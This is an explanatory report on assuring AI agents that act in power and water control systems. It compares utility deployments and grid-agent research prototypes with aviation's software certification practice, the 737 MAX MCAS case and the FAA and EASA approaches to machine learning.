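# Assurance of AI agents that control power, water and other critical infrastructure

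## How are power and water systems controlled, and where do AI agents act in them?

Power grids, waterworks and similar services run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors physical processes or changes them directly, for example by starting a pump, closing a valve or opening a circuit breaker. Utilities and researchers are now placing AI agents alongside OT and, in a few cases, inside it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, to plan, call other programs as tools and act towards a goal.

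Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation, the car industry and the process industries have assured control software for decades, and nearly all of their practice is designed for software that stays the same until someone deliberately changes it. AI suppliers, however, replace their models every few months. Whether the older practice works for AI agents depends partly on where in a control system an agent sits and what it can do there.

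### From the sensor to the office network

The smallest unit of automatic control is the loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a set-point (the target value) and works out a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries it out. At a water works, an analyser measures the chlorine left in the treated water, and a controller speeds up or slows down a dosing pump to hold the target. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, a loop can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to complete one cycle. Loops can be nested, with one supplying the set-point for another.

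The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs a fixed program over and over. PLCs control the equipment directly, and a supervisory system oversees them. A grid or water network, whose equipment is spread over a region, uses a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, while a single large plant tends to have a distributed control system instead. In NIST's example, the SCADA server polls its field sites at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds, shows the readings to operators in a control room, and sends new set-points to the local controllers when needed.

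Engineers commonly sort these layers with the Purdue model. The version below comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. The time scales are rough. Those for the lower levels fit NIST's figures, and those from level 3 upwards are order-of-magnitude estimates.

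| Purdue level | What sits there | Time scale | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps, breakers | Milliseconds | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Milliseconds to seconds | Small pre-trained models, e.g. for spotting anomalies or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Seconds to minutes | Early signs of equipment trouble |
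| 3: site-wide supervisory | Databases of past readings, production management | Minutes to days | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Hours to months | Agents and language models for workflow; joint analysis of plant and office data |

CISA places predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Speed is part of the reason. The language-model agents described below take from several seconds to a minute and a half to complete one analysis, which is too slow for a control loop that cycles in milliseconds but fast enough for choosing the next day's pump schedule. The natural way for an agent to affect the physical process is therefore to send a set-point or switching command to the supervisory system, while the PLC below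 it keeps running as before.

### Why protection stands apart

Protection relays respond to short circuits because no control room can react in time. A relay measures current and voltage on the spot and trips a circuit breaker, typically in well under a tenth of a second. Its local programming lets it act without instructions from the control centre. The counterpart in process plants is the safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system whose only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. It normally has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves or switches. NIST associates these systems with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A water works may rely on simpler interlocks, such as a hard-wired switch that stops the dosing pump when the water stops flowing.

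Engineers keep safety systems separate from ordinary control mainly to prevent common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several supposedly independent protections fail. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for functional safety, puts this first among the reasons for separation. If the controller and the safety system share a sensor, a power supply or a piece of software, one fault can start an accident and disable the system meant to prevent it.

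There is a second reason, which HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, brings out. When ordinary control fails, it raises the demand rate, meaning how often the safety system has to step in. To a first approximation:

frequency of harm = demand rate × probability that the safety system fails when needed

Suppose a tank under ordinary control reaches its limit once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one demand in a hundred. Harm then occurs about once in a thousand years. If a new agent drives the tank to its limit once a month, harm occurs about once in eight years, and the same safety system is no longer adequate. Both estimates assume that the control and safety layers fail independently.

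Safety systems are less independent of control systems than they used to be. NIST recounts that engineers historically built safety systems with no connection to the rest of the plant, but some newer products combine control and safety functions and let them exchange data. An agent that can reach the control functions of such a product is closer to reaching the safety functions than its owner may assume.

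### How much authority an agent has

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a cycle. The agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or calling a tool, and updates its memory before starting again. Errors can build up from one cycle to the next, and some actions cannot be undone. How serious these problems are depends on what the agent can do in a given installation, so it is useful to distinguish three degrees of authority.

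An advising agent reads data and recommends an action. If a person agrees, they carry it out through the ordinary controls. An agent that acts after approval prepares the command itself, but a person must accept it before it goes to the plant. An agent that acts alone within limits sends commands without asking for approval. The operator sets those limits in advance, and people supervise the agent as it works.

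An agent that only advises needs no ability to send commands to the plant, but once an operator can execute its proposals with a click, there is a path from the model to the pump. The main safeguard on that path is the attention of the operator, who may have accepted the last two hundred proposals unchanged.

An agent at a drinking-water plant might set the chlorine dose and the pump schedule. Too little chlorine lets pathogens through, too much makes the water unfit to drink, and a bad pump schedule can drain a storage tank. The agent could display a suggested dose, queue it for an operator to accept, or send it directly to the controller within minimum and maximum limits.

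### AI that already acts alone

The AI systems with the most authority today are mostly learned controllers or forecasting tools with one narrow task, not language models. The best-known example is the system that cools Google's data centres. DeepMind's models began recommending cooling settings to staff in 2016, and in 2018 the two companies reported that the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks choose the settings that they predict will use the least energy within safety constraints. The local control system checks those settings before applying them, and operators can take back control. In 2022 the Japanese firms Yokogawa and JSR reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days.

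The clearest example from a grid control room is at Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid. Generation and consumption have to match at every moment to hold the frequency at 50 hertz. When they drift apart, the operator buys "control energy" by calling on producers or consumers to adjust. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how Swissgrid handed this task to an in-house tool, which forecasts the imbalance, picks the cheapest suitable offers and activates them with no human step in between. According to *Optimizer Autopilot*, Swissgrid's own description of the project, the tool draws first on the reserve that control-room staff traditionally call up by hand and keeps the faster automatic reserve for critical situations. The tool therefore has authority only to call up reserve energy. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

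The tool began as decision support, but staff hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate, and between January and May 2025 the project team turned the tool into an autopilot in live operation. An advisory period can provide evidence for autonomous operation only if staff use the advice.

### Language models at grid operators

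Language models have also reached control rooms, but with far less authority. The fullest account concerns the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, a 2025 article by CAISO managers Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, announced a pilot of Genie, a tool from the software firm OATI for reviewing requests to take lines and generators out of service. It said that Genie's suggestions would be advisory and operators would still make the final decision.

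Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the tool was in production by mid-2026. One agent writes a nightly report on the next day's outages and flags anomalies. A second answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents", which are autonomous only in when they start an analysis; human reviewers still decide on the outages.

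Across much of the western United States, more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests arrive each day, and each day of outages takes about 40 hours of analyst time. Genie processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, but Khuhro, a senior executive at the vendor, reports this speed without a rate of missed problems. When the audience at an industry panel asked how to test for missed events, the answer was to compare the AI with classical methods and keep a person as a second line of defence. Human review is a limited safeguard, because a reviewer with 500 requests and a report that flags thirty of them will look hardest at those thirty.

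Other tools stay on the same side of the line:

- EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, offers a program called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and helps operators see which ones are urgent.
- Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented an alarm tool from a US national laboratory that runs on the premises instead of in the cloud.
- For power stations, Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes AI as a decision-support layer that does not control the process directly.

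Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to set maintenance priorities and forecast demand.

### Research agents that plan grid actions

In simulation, researchers have gone further, building agents that use a few standard calculations. A power-flow calculation works out the voltages and flows throughout a network from what each generator produces and each customer draws. An optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that keep the network within its limits. A contingency analysis removes one line or transformer at a time and recalculates, to find which single failures would overload something else. Conventional programs called solvers have done these calculations for decades. In the three prototypes below, the language model turns a request into calls to a solver and puts the results into words.

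*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a system built at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Its agents can open a standard test network, change a load in it, solve the optimal power flow and run outage studies. They have no connection to a real grid, and Argonne presents the system as a source of recommendations, not a replacement for operators. Every number in a reply has to come from a stored solver result. With each of six language models, GridMind solved the optimal power flow every time on a test network of 118 buses (nodes where lines, generators and loads meet).

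The results for ranking outages were less clear. Five of the six models named the same five lines as most critical, with a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, gave a different list and an overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this task, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-5 Mini was wrong or the other five missed a worse case. The solver calculated the overloads, but the language model chose what to report. In a sample session from the same paper, a solution that the solver had marked as converged showed 4,242 megawatts of load but only 3,868 megawatts of generation. The agent flagged the gap and suggested a bookkeeping mismatch, which is probably right, but an engineer would have to confirm this before using the result.

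*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to plan control actions, which the system carries out in simulation without human involvement. When voltages or line loadings leave their limits, a planning agent can open and close switches, place and run batteries, or, as a last resort under its instructions, cut customers' load. A second agent carries out the plan on a copy of the simulated network. A third reruns the power flow and reverts the changes if the plan didn't help.

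Four of the six language models cleared the violations in every test case, including cases with more than twenty at once. The two smallest models had success rates of 63% and 44%. All six set-ups used the same tools, validator and rollback, so the choice of model alone explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues call the work an exploration and not a production-ready solution, yet their conclusion describes the framework as suitable for critical infrastructure. The first description fits the evidence better, because a simulator can revert a bad plan without harm and a real utility cannot install a battery during an emergency.

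*Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) describes the most tightly restricted system, built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US government laboratory. The language model can only call 36 defined tools and cannot run its own code. The server checks the format of each call before executing it. Some tools change equipment, such as capacitors or transformer taps, but only in the simulated circuit. For common studies with several steps, the model picks a fixed script, which then carries out the steps. On a 123-bus test feeder, the system found all 28 buses with low voltage, with values identical to those from direct scripting, and proposed capacitor placements that corrected the low voltages.

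The values are identical because both routes run the same solver. Liu and colleagues note that this holds only if the agent has selected the right circuit, parameters and sequence of steps. Because a model may choose a related but wrong tool, misread an intermediate result or fill in a value that the user never gave, they want an engineer to review the output before anyone uses it for protection settings or real-time action.

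Leaving the arithmetic to a solver prevents invented numbers, but the language model can still make errors of selection and interpretation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares such systems by whether they also have an explicit verification step that fails safely. It rates GridMind's verification as implicit and Grid-Agent's as partial. PowerGraph-LLM, also in the comparison, has the language model predict the optimal power flow itself, with no solver and no check.

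### The vocabulary of assurance

Anyone who wants to let an agent act, rather than only advise, has to persuade somebody that it is safe enough. Older industries have established terms for how this is done, including "safety case" and "certification". A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. For the chlorine agent, the argument might be that the dose cannot leave a safe range because the PLC rejects any value outside it, and the evidence would be test records showing those rejections. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or an accredited body that a system meets stated requirements. A plant can have a safety case without being certified, and certifying one component does not establish that the whole plant is safe enough.

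An integrity level sets how rigorous the evidence must be, based on how much harm a failure could do. Each industry has its own scale. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, has four levels tied to failure rates. According to HSE, the lowest rate anyone may claim for a system in continuous operation is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 114,000 years.

The other end of the scale matters more for AI agents, because an operator who claims that an ordinary controller fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, about once in eleven years, must treat it as a safety system and provide the evidence required for one. An agent is exempt from those rules only while nobody relies on it to fail dangerously less often than that.

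Al-Refai and colleagues want a graded regime of this kind for agents in critical systems, modelled on those of aviation and the car industry. Any such regime needs records, but one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

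## How does aviation certify control software, and what has it done about machine learning?

Aviation has the most detailed version of the graded regime that Al-Refai and colleagues want for AI agents. Its two most influential regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approve software as part of an aircraft, engine or piece of equipment. Each approval covers one identified version of the software running on identified hardware.

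The manufacturer does most of the certification work. It assesses what could go wrong, works out how much rigour each piece of software needs, and assembles the evidence. The regulator reviews samples of that evidence during development and decides whether it meets the rules.

### From hazards to software levels

The process starts with the aircraft's functions, such as holding cabin pressure or displaying airspeed. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked wrongly or operated when it shouldn't. They sort the resulting failure conditions into five classes. A catastrophic failure typically destroys the aircraft and kills most of the people aboard. A hazardous one may kill or seriously injure a few people, or leave the crew barely able to cope. A major one noticeably increases the crew's workload or causes discomfort and possibly injuries,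 and a minor one is a nuisance. Failures in the fifth class have no effect on safety.

The worse the class, the rarer the failure has to be. For catastrophic conditions the upper limit is an average of one in a billion per flight hour, which the training firm Sassofia (2024) gives as the approximate meaning of the European rules' phrase "extremely improbable". The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. All of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may use up a hundredth of that allowance:

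10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Sassofia describes an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to occur during the whole life of all aeroplanes of one type. This roughly agrees with the numerical limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 450 million hours, so a failure exactly at the limit would occur about 0.45 times on average.

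Engineers cannot rely on a low calculated probability of failure alone. They must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) said they should also assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combination was extremely improbable, and warned that one protective technique, such as a backup, is seldom enough. The current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate the average probability of failure per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions behind it.

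Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. It fails when a combination of inputs triggers a design mistake, and no practical test programme could run for the billion hours needed to measure how often that happens. The industry therefore assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to. The level determines how thoroughly developers must develop and check the software, but does not imply a particular failure rate.

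| Level | Worst effect of failure | Limit for the failure condition, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 | Every statement and decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
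| D | Minor | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 5 | No requirement |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The counts of objectives come from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools. Some other published tables give slightly lower figures for independence.

### What DO-178C requires

The objectives come from DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published jointly. EUROCAE calls its edition ED-12C. The US and European regulators both accept it as a way of showing that airborne software meets their rules. The standard specifies what developers must show and mostly lets them choose how.

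Traceability runs through the whole standard. Developers start with system requirements, derive high-level software requirements from them, refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. At the upper levels, they must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement that explains why it exists.

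Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines independence as verification by a person who did not produce the item. The number of objectives that require independence rises from 8 at Level C to 33 at Level A.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that no test has reached. Such code may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a feature that nobody requested. At Level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), according to Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. This means they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

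The largest increase in the table is from Level D to Level C, where the number of objectives rises from 26 to 62. At Level D, developers mainly check the finished software against its high-level requirements. From Level C upwards, they must also review the design and the code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but one of them, MC/DC, can be very expensive.

DO-178C lists objectives but gives no argument that software meeting them is safe enough. In a project for the FAA called Explicate '78, NASA's Langley Research Center reconstructed that argument as an explicit assurance case. Anyone who wants to apply the objectives to another kind of software needs the argument, because meeting them may not be enough to show that such software is safe.

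### One function from hazard to evidence

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards. Suppose a manufacturer is writing the software that unlocks them. If the reversers fail to open on the runway, the wheel brakes can usually stop the aircraft, so engineers might classify that failure as minor or major. A reverser opening in flight counts as catastrophic. In 1991, one brought down a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in Thailand, killing all 223 people aboard. Software that could cause this failure on its own belongs at Level A.

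Because no single failure is allowed to have a catastrophic result, the designers also fit a separate lock on its own circuit. ARP4754A, the companion guideline for whole systems, allows lower levels for parts that are truly independent, such as two parts at Level B instead of one at Level A. The unlocking software in this simplified example stays at Level A.

Its high-level requirement might be: unlock the reversers only when both main landing gears carry weight and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. A low-level requirement names the exact signals and says how long a reading must persist before the software accepts it, say 0.2 seconds. The code then combines three conditions with "and". Four tests satisfy MC/DC:

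| Test | Left gear carries weight | Right gear carries weight | Pilot selects reverse | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlock |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Stay locked |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Stay locked |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Stay locked |

Test 1 might run every statement, and tests 1 and 4 together produce both outcomes of the decision. But if a programmer had mistakenly typed "or" between the two landing-gear conditions, the code would still pass tests 1 and 4. Tests 2 and 3 would expose the mistake. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with ten conditions, it would take 1,024, while MC/DC can need as few as eleven.

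A second engineer reviews the requirement, the code, the tests and the results. The evidence for this function is then a chain of documents that links the hazard "reverser opens in flight" to the requirement, then to a few lines of code, and then to four recorded test results.

The chain shows that the code meets the requirement, but the requirement can still be wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, and its left main gear touched down about nine seconds after the right. The software kept the thrust reversers from deploying until both main gears carried weight, as its designers had specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

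### Staged reviews and configuration control

The authority, or someone acting for it, examines the work as it proceeds. FAA practice has four reviews, known as stages of involvement:

1. The planning review takes place before most of the development. Reviewers read the developer's plans, including the proposed software level and how the team intends to meet each objective.
2. At the development review, when roughly half of the requirements, design and code exist, reviewers pick some requirements and follow them down to the code.
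3. For the verification review, they examine test cases, results and coverage with about half of that work complete.
4. The final review covers the finished version, the faults still open and the record of exactly what the developer built.

A wrong software level takes little work to correct at the planning review but a great deal at the final one. The FAA delegates many findings to qualified people, often employees of the manufacturer, who act on its behalf.

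Configuration control ties the evidence to one version of the software. Developers give each requirement, source file, test and tool an identifier, record every problem, and change approved items only through a formal procedure. An index for the finished software lists the exact files, the compiler and the build instructions, so that somebody could rebuild the same program years later. A utility that uses an AI agent through a supplier's online service usually cannot produce such an index, because it has neither the model weights nor the software that runs them.

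### How aviation handles a change

When developers change approved software, they first do a change impact analysis to work out which earlier evidence the change invalidates and what they must show again. Suppose pilots complain that the reversers open late, and the manufacturer wants to shorten the 0.2-second delay to 0.1 seconds. Only one number in the code changes, but the engineers still have to check whether a bounce or a noisy sensor could now look like a landing, whether the timing of anything else depends on the delay, and whether the hazard assessment relied on it. They update the requirement, repeat the tests that involve timing, and rerun a selection of the others to confirm that the change has not affected anything else. The earlier results of the four logic tests may still be valid, provided the analysis explains why.

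The size of a software edit is a poor predictor of its effect. The FAA's guidance on software changes also lists less obvious things to check, such as spare memory and processing time, the flow of data between components, and a new compiler, which can change the program even if the source code stays the same.

A similar judgement applies to whole aircraft. Under US rules a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or operation, and major otherwise. Under the "changed product rule", a manufacturer must by default bring the changed aircraft up to the safety standards in force when it applies for approval. It may keep older standards if the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved this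 way in 2017, as an amendment to a certificate from 1967.

Manufacturers therefore don't have to prove again that an unaltered wing is strong enough. The approach can fail, though, if someone misjudges which parts a change affects.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them further forward, which changed how the nose behaved at high angles of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

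MCAS originally acted only in tight, high-speed turns. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to slower flight, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger a much stronger push during an ordinary climb.

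Boeing rated unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", and that rating determined how closely it was examined. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee noted in its 2019 report on the Lion Air flight 610 accident that the more rigorous analyses of component failures were required only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. It also found that Boeing had not considered repeated activation. On that flight, on 29 October 2018, a sensor was reading 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the crew lost control. All 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

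The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended stabiliser movement in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots faced several apparent emergencies at once. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

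A third inquiry, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the approval. This international panel of regulators, with members from NASA, reported in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. The panel wanted regulators to evaluate every change by starting with the whole aircraft rather than the altered part.

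MCAS broadly did what its specification said, so more testing of the code against it would not have prevented the accidents. The error came earlier, in a hazard rating that Boeing kept after giving the software more authority and requiring fewer conditions for it to activate. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with a revised MCAS that compared both angle-of-attack sensors and acted only once per high-angle event.

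### Where machine learning breaks the chain

If the manufacturer replaced the three conditions for the thrust reverser with a neural network trained on recorded landings, it could no longer show step by step how the software follows from its requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains why. A conventional designer derives low-level requirements from high-level ones and can justify each step. In a trained network, the lowest level is the network itself, perhaps thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The FAA adds that engineers may also be unable to list the ways such a component could misbehave, which they need to do for a failure analysis.

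Structural coverage also stops working for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%. Coverage exposed a mistyped "or" in ordinary code, but engineers can learn almost nothing about a network from it.

The way machine learning is developed also fits poorly with aviation's working practices. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts machine learning's repeated cycles of training and adjustment with aviation's sequence of documents and reviews. It cites a literature review which found that formal proof, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's architecture each meet only some of the certification objectives. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning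 in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

Regulators have kept the hazard assessment and the assurance levels, and are looking for new kinds of evidence to replace those that can't be produced for machine learning. They have also restricted which kinds of machine learning they will consider.

### Learned and learning AI at the FAA

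The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before it enters service and stays the same while it operates, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. A manufacturer can assess a learned model during design, have it accepted and then monitor it in service like other equipment. Learning AI has no final version to assess, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats assurance of learning AI as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, possibly with repeated certification.

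A learned model still counts as learned, rather than learning, after an update. A manufacturer may collect data in service, retrain the model offline and deploy the result, but each new version goes through safety assurance again. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often models can be updated. It wants future methods to make the effort for a revision "sufficient and proportional", but does not specify what that would involve. By this definition, an AI agent that runs on a frozen model is learned AI. A replacement deployed three months later is also learned AI, but needs its own assurance.

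The FAA prefers to gain experience on real, low-risk projects. In one, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Pilots decide whether to follow the advice, so a failure would be minor and the software belongs at Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins told the FAA about the network's design, operating domain (the range of conditions it is meant for), training data and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how Collins could show compliance and recorded this in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses for questions that existing guidance does not settle.

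Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say the project shows that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. It shows this only for an easy case, because the neural network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers presumably had a reference answer for any input they wanted to test. They would have no such reference for an agent that plans switching on a power grid under unfamiliar conditions.

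### The draft standard for machine learning

The industry's main attempt to fill the gap is a document called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and SAE International, a US engineering body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The committee intends it to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that EASA will recognise the document as a means of compliance.

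Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. The draft adds another V in front of it, making a W. In the first V, developers define what the model must do, collect and check the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the trained model in software or hardware, show that it still performs as it did after training, and integrate it into the aircraft under existing standards. The evidence for the learning stage, called learning assurance, is meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model works on inputs it was not trained on.

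According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue of the standard covers only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known correct answers. It goes no higher than Level C, so developers cannot use it for a system that the hazard assessment places at Level A or B. It also leaves out information security and human factors. A second issue is to cover reinforcement learning.

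These limits would exclude several systems that interest infrastructure operators. The Japanese distillation-column controller was trained by reinforcement learning, and most large language models are partly trained that way. An agent whose worst mistake could poison a town's drinking water would need a stricter level than Level C on any reasonable reading of the failure classes.

The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due at the end of June 2027.

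Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. Publication alone will not settle this disagreement. The FAA would rather see requirements and measurements for the finished product: how closely outputs match the expected values, how large the error is likely to be in use, how much a small change in the input alters the output, and whether the data cover the whole operating domain. The difference matters to any organisation that buys a model instead of training one, such as a utility, because the buyer can measure how the model behaves on its own cases but cannot produce records of how the supplier trained it.

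### EASA's levels and proposals

EASA began with general guidance and plans to turn it into rules. The guidance classifies AI by how much authority people give it. This scale is separate from software levels A to E, which reflect the harm a failure could cause. The descriptions of Levels 0 to 3 below follow EASA (2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The sublevels follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the agency's latest guidance. The last column gives approximate equivalents for a water or power plant.

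| EASA level | Who decides | Comparable agent at a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorts archived sensor data |
| 1A and 1B | A person decides, with help in perceiving the situation (1A) or choosing an action (1B) | Recommends a chlorine dose, or prepares a command for approval |
| 2A and 2B | AI can decide and act, while a person oversees it and can override it at any moment | Changes set-points while an operator watches |
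| 3A | AI has full authority, and a person can step in after an alert | Runs a site at night with an operator on call |
| 3B | AI has full authority, with no person involved | Runs a site with no human oversight |

Between 2021 and 2024 EASA published two "concept papers" on Levels 1 and 2, which give non-binding guidance on what the agency expects. The second, Issue 02 of March 2024, covers only machine learning, including deep learning. EASA's long-term plan includes large language models, but that issue does not cover them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none in items at Level A or B. They also report that if a manufacturer changes the hardware or software that runs a model, an impact analysis must establish which assurance objectives to reassess, even if the weights stay the same.

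EASA issued the first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act and adapted the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply this generic framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

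EASA's position on updates is close to the FAA's. In comments quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency rules out models that keep learning during operation in certified environments. Developers must retrain offline and introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change process, with monitoring in service to detect deviations.

In June, EASA (2026) released Issue 03 of the concept paper as a proposal, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of rules and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations with no person present. The first issue of ED-324 will not cover these techniques or degrees of authority.

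The blog post reads the introduction to Issue 03 as cautiously opening the way for ready-made large language models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful performance evaluation. Since nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system, EASA aims to bound the uncertainty. It treats a declared operating domain as a substitute for traceability. Developers who cannot show which requirement produced an output can at least show that the system was working under conditions they had tested. The proposal also allows "shadow operations" to collect evidence from real use. That evidence is most useful where the operating domain is easy to describe, as with cruise altitudes, and much weaker for an agent that accepts any instruction in plain English.

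Certification has normally considered only the harm a system does when it fails. Under the Issue 03 proposal, if a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, the system's required assurance level could be reduced by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would reward systems that prevent accidents, but it would also mean accepting weaker evidence about failures because of predicted benefits, and the MCAS assessment shows that predictions about pilots and software can be badly wrong.

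The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is more sceptical than the regulator. It told Halldale that people must keep sole authority over decisions. It objects to rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and it considers AI unsuitable for those settings if nobody can follow its reasoning.

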